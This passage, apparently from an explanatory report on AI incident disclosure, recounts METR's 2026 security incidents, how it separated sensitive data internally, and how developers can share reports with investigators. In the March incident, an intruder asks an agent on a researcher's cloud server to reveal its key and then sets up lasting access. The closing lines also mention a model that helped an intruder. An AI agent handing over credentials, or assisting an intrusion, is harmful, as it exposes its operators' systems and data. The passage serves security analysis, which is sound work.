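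The full record of an incident such as the Hugging Face attack contains material from the last two classes. METR uses internal barriers to keep most of its researchers from accessing such material. Both of its security incidents in 2026 tested this arrangement.

The theft of its key for public models in March involved data from the second class. A researcher had put an app on a personal cloud server, and METR suspects that the intruder found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for carelessly built AI tools. The intruder asked an agent on the server to reveal its key, then set up lasting access. The barriers limited the damage because the researcher had no access to more sensitive material.

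The second incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to the most advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR shut down nearly all of its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it investigated.

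Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a database open to queries through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only data from the second class, but it also held some from the third, and a bug made that data reachable. METR took the service offline during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

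METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident, and its account gives specific reasons. Still, it avoided a leak in May partly through luck. The barriers depend on staff classifying each file correctly, and someone had put sensitive transcripts in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added more monitoring.

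Developers can let recipients read a report without keeping a copy. OpenAI did this with METR's team, and Illinois will let developers impose similar conditions on auditors. A developer could maintain access until the investigators have finished their final draft, so they can check their text against the evidence.

Some details should stay out of shared reports altogether. A competitor's security team can fix the scheduler without Finch-3's weights or its thousands of transcripts, and if Larkfield doesn't send them, they can't be stolen from that team. But an inspector who has to explain why the model helped the intruder does need the transcripts. Larkfield then has to weigh the risk of creating another copy against the possibility that nobody outside the company ever checks its explanation.
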